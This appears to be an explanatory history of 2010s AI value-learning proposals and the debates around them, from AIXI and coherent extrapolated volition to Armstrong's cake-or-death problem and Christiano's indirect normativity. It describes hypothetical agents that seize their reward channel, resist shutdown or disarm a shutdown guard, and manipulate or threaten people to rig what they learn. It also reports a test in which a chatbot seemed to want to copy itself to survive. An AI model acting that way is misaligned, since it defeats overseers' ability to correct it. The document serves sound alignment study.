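# Value learning and alignment proposals of the 2010s and how they were debated

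## The problem and the people who worked on it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. One part of it, value loading, is the problem of getting the intended values into a system, by whatever method. Between 2011 and 2018 a small number of researchers, most of them in California, Oxford and London, worked out several methods that did not require a programmer to write the values down, and debated them in papers, blogs and web forums. They had in mind machines far more capable than any that then existed. They gave up on written goals because of earlier arguments, most of them made between 2001 and 2012, and some mathematics about idealised agents.

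### Agents, utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a parcel by a short route or a long one. The short route has a 95% chance of a fast delivery, worth 10, and a 5% chance of knocking somebody over, worth −100. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. The long route guarantees a slow delivery, worth 8, so the robot takes the long route. If the programmer forgot about collisions, they would count for 0 and the short route would score 9.5. The robot would then take the short route, even though its skill and its estimate of the risk were unchanged.

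The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gave the usual reason to expect advanced machines to resemble this model in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before. By a theorem from economics, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing back. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. Omohundro expected a machine that could inspect and rewrite its own code to remove all such flaws, including those that no competitor had yet exploited. The theorem constrains only the form of an agent's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, pointed out on a mailing list in 2004 that the original mathematics derives an agent's wants from its decisions.

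In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a signal instead of a utility function over outcomes. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that make the total reward large. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter, then at a research institute in Lugano, gave this idea its most general form. He defined an agent, AIXI, with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in knowledge of its surroundings. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it has observed so far, and drops a program when a new observation contradicts it. Shorter programs get more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. AIXI then looks ahead through all its possible actions to the end of its lifetime, averages the total reward over the weighted programs, and takes the first step of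 the best plan.

No computer can carry out this calculation, but approximations can run. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described one that had learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. For people worried about powerful AI, AIXI was useful mainly as a thought experiment, because they could ask what a perfect reward maximiser would do. Hutter meant humans to supply the reward, writing that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but AIXI's definition does not require the reward to reflect what those humans had in mind.

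### Wireheading

An agent that takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the intended task is wireheading. The word comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. In his 2012 survey, Hutter asked whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward. He thought it probably would not, because it would then die and lose its future reward, but he referred readers to two colleagues who had reached a different result.

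In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what the sensors receive. A reinforcement learner sets the box to show the maximum reward, 1, forever. It does so at the latest when the probability it assigns to such a box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes that an agent that doesn't try to use the box gets the full reward whenever no box exists.

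Ring and Orseau tried three other designs. An agent with a fixed goal, defined by what it observes, uses the delusion box to fake the observations that signal success. An agent that scores points for correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it gains most from observations it could not foresee.

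Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In the case they analysed, the best possible reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. This partly answers Hutter's objection, because the deluded learner still receives true information about the world and uses it to stay alive. The result is only suggestive, because they offered "arguments" where they lacked proofs, nobody can build the agents they studied, and the survival result assumes that the agent's code can take only two forms.

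Omohundro had already proposed a repair. A chess robot that maximises the number in its "games won" register can simply increase the number, and Omohundro thought the problem would go away if the utility function referred to actual games. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, similarly argued in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent should compute utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. Even if Hibbard's repair works, somebody still has to specify which states of the world are good. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals in 2013, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, and judged the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity. Daniel Dewey had rejected reinforcement learning altogether in 2011 because of the gap between reward and value.

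### Why written goals looked hopeless

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Louie Helm collected the reasons for thinking that nobody could state moral principles that would be safe to enforce literally. They asked the reader to imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them to the letter forever. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant moment. If told to minimise suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people until they want nothing except to lie on the ground.

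Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected rules as a way to make a powerful machine safe. They argued that the machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and that a rule within its goals, such as a ban on harming humans, would need exact definitions of "harm" and "humans". They distrusted learning from examples too, and repeated the well-known, probably apocryphal, story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They concluded that goal designs must be explicit to be safe, a view much of the field had dropped by 2018.

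These examples rest on what writers of the time called the complexity of value, the claim that human values have many parts and no short description. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated it by crudely treating human motivation as a sum of some 245 components of utility. A programmer who transferred ten of them perfectly would have built a machine that disregards the other 235. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky's usual example was boredom: beings with all our values except a dislike of repetition might replay a single best experience for ever. The economist Robin Hanson, who had followed the whole series of essays, replied that he still disagreed. The argument soon became familiar on LessWrong, the main forum for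 these ideas. When Yudkowsky presented it at a 2011 conference, a reader commenting on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* called it "mostly stuff we've heard before".

In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most of these men did not notice and went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Findings like this show that people report their own preferences badly, which is a direct problem for anyone who wants to write values down. They do not rule out that a machine could learn those values in some other way.

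A mistake in a machine's goals would matter less if an intelligent machine corrected it unprompted. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued against relying on this. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have that skill and remain unmoved by moral facts, even if such facts exist and would move a fully rational being. Bostrom allowed small exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not establish which goals real systems are likely to have, and Bostrom was explicit that it leaves open how hard any given goal would be to install.

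The designers also could not count on correcting the mistake themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with very different goals would share certain tendencies unless somebody designed against them. A capable chess robot will resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. It will try to acquire more computers and energy because they let it play more chess. It will also guard its utility function, since a later version with other goals would play less. Omohundro acknowledged unusual cases in which an agent gains by changing its goals, for instance by adopting a visible taste for revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom restated the idea as instrumental convergence and disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He thought a machine might preserve itself for the same reason people file tax returns, which is that doing so serves their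 other ends.

People still use the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes it after describing a test in which a chatbot seemed to want to survive. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that the company was shutting it down in order to abandon that goal, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Such a test can show what a system does when given an overriding goal, but it is poor evidence that systems have a survival instinct of their own.

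The prospect of an intelligence explosion made the problem urgent. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested around 1960 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, until human abilities were far behind. If that happened quickly, the first such system would have whatever goals its makers had managed to give it, and they could not try again. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's successor collected their exchanges as a book in 2013. Hanson expected gains to come from many places and spread among competitors, so that no single project would leap ahead of the world. If progress were slow and widely shared, people could find bad goals and repair them one system at a time, and the case for solving value loading in advance would be much weaker.

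### Coherent extrapolated volition

A designer who cannot write down a list of values may still be able to define good outcomes by a procedure for discovering what is good, an approach Bostrom later called indirect normativity. The best-known version was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the 2004 essay of that name.

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but goes against his "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where those predicted wishes agree.

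Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would measure agreement by the strength and clarity of people's preferences as well as their number, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. If the predictions became too uncertain, the machine would stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, whose first job was to work out what sort of AI, if any, humanity would want in its place. The programmers would then not have to settle every moral question correctly at the first attempt.

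The proposal does not specify how to turn knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition. The essay calls this step "something complicated", and Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write it as an ordinary program. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favoured the approach, still had to ask which procedure to use, whose values to include, whether the values would converge, and whether anybody could run the extrapolation without doing harm. Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* objected that if the extrapolation fails and the machine does not act, nothing stops another group from building a superintelligence by other means. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost at once because it had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

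Coherent extrapolated volition lasted anyway, because there was no better statement of the aim. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presented it to machine ethics specialists as an alternative to programming in a moral theory. Researchers who later took up value loading either tried to make the extrapolation precise or looked for a way to do without it.

### The groups and forums

The Singularity Institute published the first long treatment of the subject, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in 2001. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that no other organisation had even tried to plan for the possibility that an AI's programmers had chosen its morality badly. The places where people later debated the subject appeared over the next fourteen years.

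| Group or forum | Start | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Non-profit in California; took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; closed in 2024 |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Public forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson debated |
| Paul Christiano's blogs | By 2012 | *Ordinary Ideas*, then *AI Alignment* from about 2014; Christiano trained in theoretical computer science |
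| Open Philanthropy | 2014 | Funder with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | 2015 | MIRI's site for short technical notes |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | By 2017 | Research groups inside two leading AI companies |
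| AI Alignment Forum | 2018 | Successor to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, with close links to LessWrong |

AI safety research received little money for most of this period. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity in Massachusetts, divided about $7 million, most of it from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, among 37 projects. Two years later Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI alone.

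Because the field was small, some people worked with several of its organizations. Muehlhauser moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, and Dewey moved there from the Future of Humanity Institute. Orseau joined DeepMind. Christiano worked with MIRI, advised Open Philanthropy on its grants, and joined OpenAI in 2017.

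## Dewey's value learners and the cake-or-death problem

A designer who cannot write down the right utility function could give the agent a pool of candidates and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such an agent a value learner. It is uncertain which utility function is right and updates on evidence while it acts. Much of the later work on the idea dealt with the problem that such an agent can influence what it learns through its actions.

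### From rewards to a pool of utility functions

Dewey compared three kinds of agent. In simplified notation, e is everything the agent has done and observed so far, a is an action it could take next, and h is a possible complete history, running from the agent's start to a fixed time horizon. Each agent gives every available action a score, V(a), and takes the action with the highest score. A reinforcement learner uses

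V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × R(h)

Here P(h | e, a) is the probability of history h if the agent takes action a after e, R(h) is the total reward in h, and Σₕ sums over all possible histories. The agent's own later actions are part of h, so it has to predict them too.

The formula contains the rewards but not the reason for giving them. It therefore favours wireheading once the agent is capable of it, because a history in which the agent seizes its reward channel has a higher R(h). Dewey concluded that very intelligent agents of this type would often work at cross-purposes with people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar claim: if the reward from rewiring exceeds any genuine reward, the best policy is to rewire whenever possible, whatever the agent believes about the world.

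When Tyler (2011) posted Dewey's draft to a Usenet group, a reader named Curt Welch complained that it defined reinforcement learning machines without using the term or citing the field. The published abstract uses the term throughout. But Welch agreed that reward maximisers would succumb to wireheading.

Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, replaces the total reward with a utility function U that the designer supplies:

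V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × U(h)

This agent gains nothing by seizing a reward channel, because no reward appears in its score. It might still fake its observations, as the goal-seeking agent with a delusion box did. But h also records the agent's actions, so U can give a low score to any history in which the agent built such a box, if the designer thought of it. Muehlhauser and Helm adopted Dewey's distinction and set reward maximisers aside, partly because an agent that does not model itself might be unable to improve its own hardware. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later gave a more rigorous treatment. It defines a general class of utility functions for agents like AIXI, and finds that earlier proposals had only suggested one.

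Somebody still has to write U, which is the task that had looked hopeless. The value learner spreads its bets over a pool of candidates:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × Σᵤ U(h) × P(U | h)

The inner sum runs over every utility function U in the pool, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in h. The agent therefore judges each possible future using what it would know about values in that future.

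A 2016 LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich. The person is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which before delivering. If a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1, a value learner scores checking at 0.9 and guessing at 0.5, so it checks. A drone that judged the plan by its present utility function, which weights the two destinations equally, would score a delivery to either one at 0.5 and gain nothing by checking.

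The formula leaves most of the work to the designer. In a 2012 note on value loading, Dewey listed what was missing: a way to represent possible worlds, a pool of utility functions over them, a rule for the probability that each function is correct, and a way to add the functions together. Even the meaning of "correct" was unsettled, since it could mean that a utility function is true or that people believe in it.

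A reader of that note observed that the inner sum depends only on the history, so it is itself a complicated utility function. The designer specifies P(U | h) where an observation-utility maximiser would have U, and the agent maximises the resulting sum. If some histories lead to a utility function that is easy to satisfy, the agent will steer towards them because they score well.

### Cake or death

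Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a concrete example of this problem in *Cake, or death!* (2012), named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions. One awards a point for every cake the agent gives someone, and the other awards a point for every death the agent causes. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. There is no penalty for asking, and the answer will remove the agent's uncertainty.

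In what Armstrong called the naive version, the agent uses the same probabilities for the two utility functions whatever the programmer says. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" half the time and make one cake, and to hear "death" half the time and cause three deaths. By its present values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth the average, 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask, because it mistakenly judges what it will do after learning by the values it held before.

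Letting the probabilities depend on the world the agent ends up in fixes the problem. In the world where the programmer says "cake", the cake utility function is certainly correct and the cake is worth 1. In the world where the programmer says "death", the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is now worth 2, so the agent asks. The value-learning drone reasons this way. However, Armstrong (2015) wrote in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that Dewey's paper mixed the two approaches by not separating worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

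The agent still has a subtler fault. If it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", it will avoid asking. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay split and it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5.

| Version | Value of asking | Value of not asking | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values judge later actions | 1 | 1.5 | Doesn't ask |
| Values depend on the world, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 | Asks |
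| Values depend on the world, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | Doesn't ask |

If the quantities were reversed, so that the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would go to some trouble to hear the answer it expects. Armstrong called this behaviour motivated value selection and described how a capable agent might do this. It could question people when they are tired, or word a moral dilemma to get the reply it wants. In the extreme, it could threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions.

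*Cake, or death!* proposes a condition that rules this out, which Armstrong called conservation of expected correctness. Write C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every action a and every u in the pool,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent expects, on average, to assign to u after taking the action, and it must equal the current probability. Asking may still move the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

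According to a footnote in Dewey's paper, the axioms of probability already ensure this. *value learners and wireheading* repeats the claim for "well-behaved" probability distributions, and that condition matters. The axioms guarantee that the agent's probability for a hypothesis, given the action it is about to take, is the average of the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards. That average is guaranteed to be the same for every action only if the hypothesis is about something the action cannot affect. "The programmer prefers cake" may qualify, but "the programmer has said that cake is right" does not, because the agent can avoid the conversation. Dewey's formula allows a designer to write P(U | h) in terms of what the programmer has said.

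One reader replied to Armstrong that the problem goes away if a "world" includes the answers to questions the agent never asks. Once the agent predicts "cake", it then knows the programmer would say "cake", whether or not it asks. Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, so if the agent doesn't ask, its world contains no answer. The reader also saw the appeal of Armstrong's definition. Including unasked questions does remove the problem, but the designer must then define correct values by what people would say, which is harder to specify than what they do say.

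Conservation of expected correctness also turned out to be too weak a condition. In Armstrong's 2015 example, an agent can make either three of one item or one of another, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy item, which has a 0.5 probability of being the moral option, so the expected value is 1.5. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the moral option is the hard one, the agent would prefer not to hear it, because it would then make only one item, worth 1. Yet the probabilities of the two utility functions are 0.5 before and after, and the condition holds throughout. Armstrong therefore also required the equation to hold conditional on any fact, but did not know how to design an agent that satisfies this, and suspected that the requirement might be too strict to be useful.

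### Paying the agent not to care

Armstrong's other approach, compensating the agent for changes in its values, began as a proposal for shutting an AI down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard ready to blow up an AI if it turns on people. A clever AI would stop the guard first. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if the explosives don't go off and 0 if they do. Armstrong's correction adds 100 to every outcome in which they go off, so the AI expects the same utility either way and gains nothing by disarming them.

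The correction is defined over a set of worlds that share the same history up to the explosion. In each world where the explosion happens, it subtracts the average utility of the exploding worlds in the set and adds the average utility of the others. To keep those averages well defined, the signal passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets it through. The AI then plans as if the explosives would never go off, but without having false beliefs about them. Engineers would need to be able to edit the utility function but not to understand it. However, the AI would not protect the explosives and might take them apart if it needed the materials.

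In *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), Armstrong extended this to changes of values. The post starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks a second charity a tenth as good. If somebody else gives £9 to the first charity, the donor can send the £10 to the second and lose nothing. An AI designer can pay in utility instead of pounds. When the agent switches from utility function v to utility function w, its overall score becomes

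w + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The middle term is what the agent would have expected from v if it had kept v, and the last term is what it expects from w after the switch.

In the cake-or-death problem, the agent expects a utility of 1.5 if it doesn't ask. If it asks and hears "cake", it makes a cake worth 1 and receives 0.5 in compensation. If it hears "death", it causes deaths worth 3 and loses 1.5. The total is 1.5 in every case, so the agent has no reason to ask or to avoid asking. A value learner that did not know the answer would value asking at 2 and give up as much as 0.5 to hear the answer.

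*Learning values versus indifference* (2017) treats this as a general trade-off. An ordinary value learner has a motive to learn and to protect its learning process, but usually also a motive to bias that process, while an indifferent agent has none of these motives. Armstrong tried to combine the advantages of both by adjusting rewards so that all possible answers were equally attractive, but could not get it to work. Armstrong had also noted in 2015 that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

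One reader of the 2014 post objected that the proposal wasn't value learning, because the AI "just holds still while values are force-fed to it", and a saboteur could supply the values. Armstrong answered that the agent would resist every change except the kind its designers had specified. The reader asked how the designers would specify the allowed changes, and imagined an AI that replaces its utility function with a more compressible one to free up memory.

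Paul Christiano questioned whether any of this was needed. He thought the agent should simply have beliefs about what is valuable and maximise expected utility over both its factual and its moral uncertainty. It could then not change the right answer by manipulating people, just as it could not change a physical fact by managing the news. Armstrong replied with the example of a rule that something is bad if and only if a human says so. An agent with that rule could stop anything from ever being bad by killing all humans. To exclude such cases, the designer would need to define what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated".

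Christiano proposed modeling people's wishes as the cause of what they say, so that an agent would treat words it had extracted by pressure as poor evidence of those wishes. He also argued that indifference amounts to giving the AI a near-certain belief that its values will not change, and that Armstrong had not produced a case where the two designs behave differently. Armstrong maintained that the indifferent agent's beliefs remain accurate.

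Christiano made the stronger case about what a well-designed learner would do, and Armstrong never showed that such a learner would manipulate anyone. The remaining dispute was about whether anyone could build one. Another commenter pointed out that a young AI might have to take its values from an input field that programmers control, because nobody could yet define the programmers' true wishes as something the AI could not influence. Indifference was meant to make such a crude system behave acceptably in the meantime.

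Two recent papers each address one half of the trade-off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims for corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to work to prevent updates. Each action then receives the value it would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them. The bonus gives the agent a reason to accept corrections but not to seek them. In a simulated grid where one tile may trigger a shutdown request, the agent is meant to walk straight to its target and accept the request if it comes. An incentive of this kind may be necessary in practice, since *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models were less accepting of future reversals of their strong preferences than smaller ones, although it did not show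 that any of them resisted such changes.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recover the motive to learn by proving that, under broad conditions, an agent that thinks it might discover something gains on average by reflecting before it chooses. The proof requires the agent's present valuation of an option to equal the average valuation it expects to have after thinking the option through, which is close to Armstrong's conservation condition. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The theorem is about agents who clarify their own values, though, and Armstrong had found the averaging condition hard to build in.

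### Learning without steering

*value learners and wireheading* suggests a quick test for any design, which is to ask whether the AI would raise its expected utility by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Even an AI that only flags handwritten 9s can fail if people correct its utility function and its actions can influence those people. The post's remedy is to have the agent predict the corrections using a model that leaves out its own influence.

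The post also raises a difficulty about computing power. Dewey's agent looks ahead to a fixed horizon, which no real system could do in full. An agent that looks only N steps ahead has a reason to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, because its later selves would otherwise start caring about a period it ignores. The comments illustrate this with a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. Worrying about repayment two years later would spoil the plan, so the best plan includes some way to stop the worrying.

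In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a constraint that did not require designers to list forbidden actions. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, but they prove that without a constraint, such an agent scores actions exactly as a reinforcement learner does.

In one of their examples, an agent playing chess can reach a neutral position or lose, and can set its reward sensor to any reading. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct view that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the view that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both views. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only the view that losing is worth 1, so the agent becomes certain of that view and scores the plan at 1.

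Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict, for every state an action might lead to, both what its sensor will read and what the state is really worth according to its present beliefs about the utility function. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Fixing the sensor at 1 makes a reading of 1 certain, but the agent still thinks it unlikely that a loss is worth 1, so the constraint rules out the plan. For permitted actions the reward drops out of the score, and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent tries to avoid it.

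Every permitted action satisfies a version of Armstrong's conservation condition. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you learn whether there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look. In a toy simulation with 20 states, a reinforcement learner always chose a state that faked the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states where the sensor reported the reward accurately.

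The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which designers would have to ensure. Everitt and Hutter further assume that an agent does not tamper with its sensor without a reason, since tampering usually has some downside. Such downsides do seem to matter in practice. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a reward signal that agents could refill themselves was worse than no signal, and a modest penalty for refilling was enough to restore performance on the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later set out design principles that remove the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or the information it receives.

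*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the most complete analysis of the original problem. It describes a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, no policy changes the expected result, which is essentially the 2012 condition. In an uninfluenceable process, the result depends only on facts about the environment, as it does when both parents are sure to give the same advice.

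An unriggable learning process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that makes the reward depend on the other colour winning, without changing which colour the agent plays. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses it anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

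They also trained simple agents on a small grid. The money, the stethoscope and the father were each one step from the start, in different directions, and the mother was two steps away. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent asked neither of them and went for the money. It valued this at 4.9 because its estimate stayed split between the careers, but the correct reward function gave −0.1. It behaved like the agent that foresees the answer "cake" and avoids asking. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money.

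Armstrong and colleagues' remedy resembles the 2012 reply about unasked questions. If an agent's goal is to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the function itself. If its goal is instead the reward function that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing about that function by writing its own. On the grid, the agent with the counterfactual goal took the stethoscope at once when both parents would have said "doctor". This settles the theoretical question much as Christiano had wanted, by treating values as facts that the agent can discover but not change. In practice, though, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to get the definitions right beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

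All these remedies assume a settled answer exists for the agent to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people's preferences change over time, partly because of the AI's influence. It compares eight ways to define what the AI should aim for. Each either leads the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious.

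## Christiano's simulated human as a definition of values

A value learner is safest when it is trying to learn a fact that it cannot change. In April 2012, Paul Christiano tried to specify such a fact mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, an essay he drafted mostly while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute. He defined good outcomes by what one particular person would decide after thinking for as long as necessary with the help of an unlimited computer. Christiano (2012) described this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that a machine could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a catastrophe. He wrote that he did not think it was an adequate solution.

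### A number that nobody computes

The definition has two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of a human brain that researchers could define without understanding the brain. They would record a large amount of data about a real person, for example by brain imaging. *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes H as the simplest system that would match the data. "Simplest" means having the shortest program, and AIXI also uses program length to weight its hypotheses.

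T is the environment, a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Christiano wrote that the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would specify it well enough, as would a version of Python with unlimited memory. The simulated person could first program pleasant surroundings, then create colleagues to work with, and this community could spend centuries considering what the AI should do. At the end, the process outputs a single number, U, which the AI tries to maximize.

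An AI can affect the result of this fixed calculation because the people inside can simulate worlds like ours, including the AI itself. They can watch what it does there and output a high number if they approve. The real AI makes the same decisions as its simulated copy, so it can expect a higher number if it decides to behave well. The people inside could also favour an AI that replaces itself with a better design, so they would not have to write out human values in full.

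No machine could run this calculation, but Christiano expected the AI to form sound beliefs about U without doing so. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define. Nobody could count these primes, but mathematicians can estimate their number closely. An AI that could reason as well as people do would avoid torturing anyone, because people already suspect that U would be low if it did.

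A machine that perfectly pursued Christiano's goal would bring about whatever the person wanted after long reflection, provided that H really describes a person and the person stays sane, whereas perfectly pursuing a goal such as maximising pleasure would lead to disaster. He argued that researchers facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". But he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He valued the definition because critics could raise concrete objections to it, but not to a vague appeal to idealised wishes such as coherent extrapolated volition.

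The definition does not specify which moral theory is right. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a post about a later design, preferred Christiano's for this reason. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the engineering still contains hidden moral choices. Somebody has to choose whose brain to copy, at what age, how long to let it think, and whether it can feel hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but someone who could not go hungry might lose some sympathy with people who do. How much these choices matter depends on whether different people would reach similar conclusions after enough reflection, which nobody knows.

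### Objections on LessWrong

Christiano announced the essay on LessWrong at the request of cousin_it, a regular contributor, who thought there was at last "a viable attack" on the problem of Friendly AI, the forum's term for an AI with good values. Most of the other replies were objections.

One critic saw no point in handing the problem to imaginary researchers on an imaginary computer, and compared the plan to building a city on the moon to solve global warming. Mitchell Porter developed this complaint in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, which says the idea has "zero practical value". Porter wanted researchers to find out how human brains make decisions, work out how that process would improve itself by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. Porter expected nonhuman AI to exist before anyone could emulate a whole brain.

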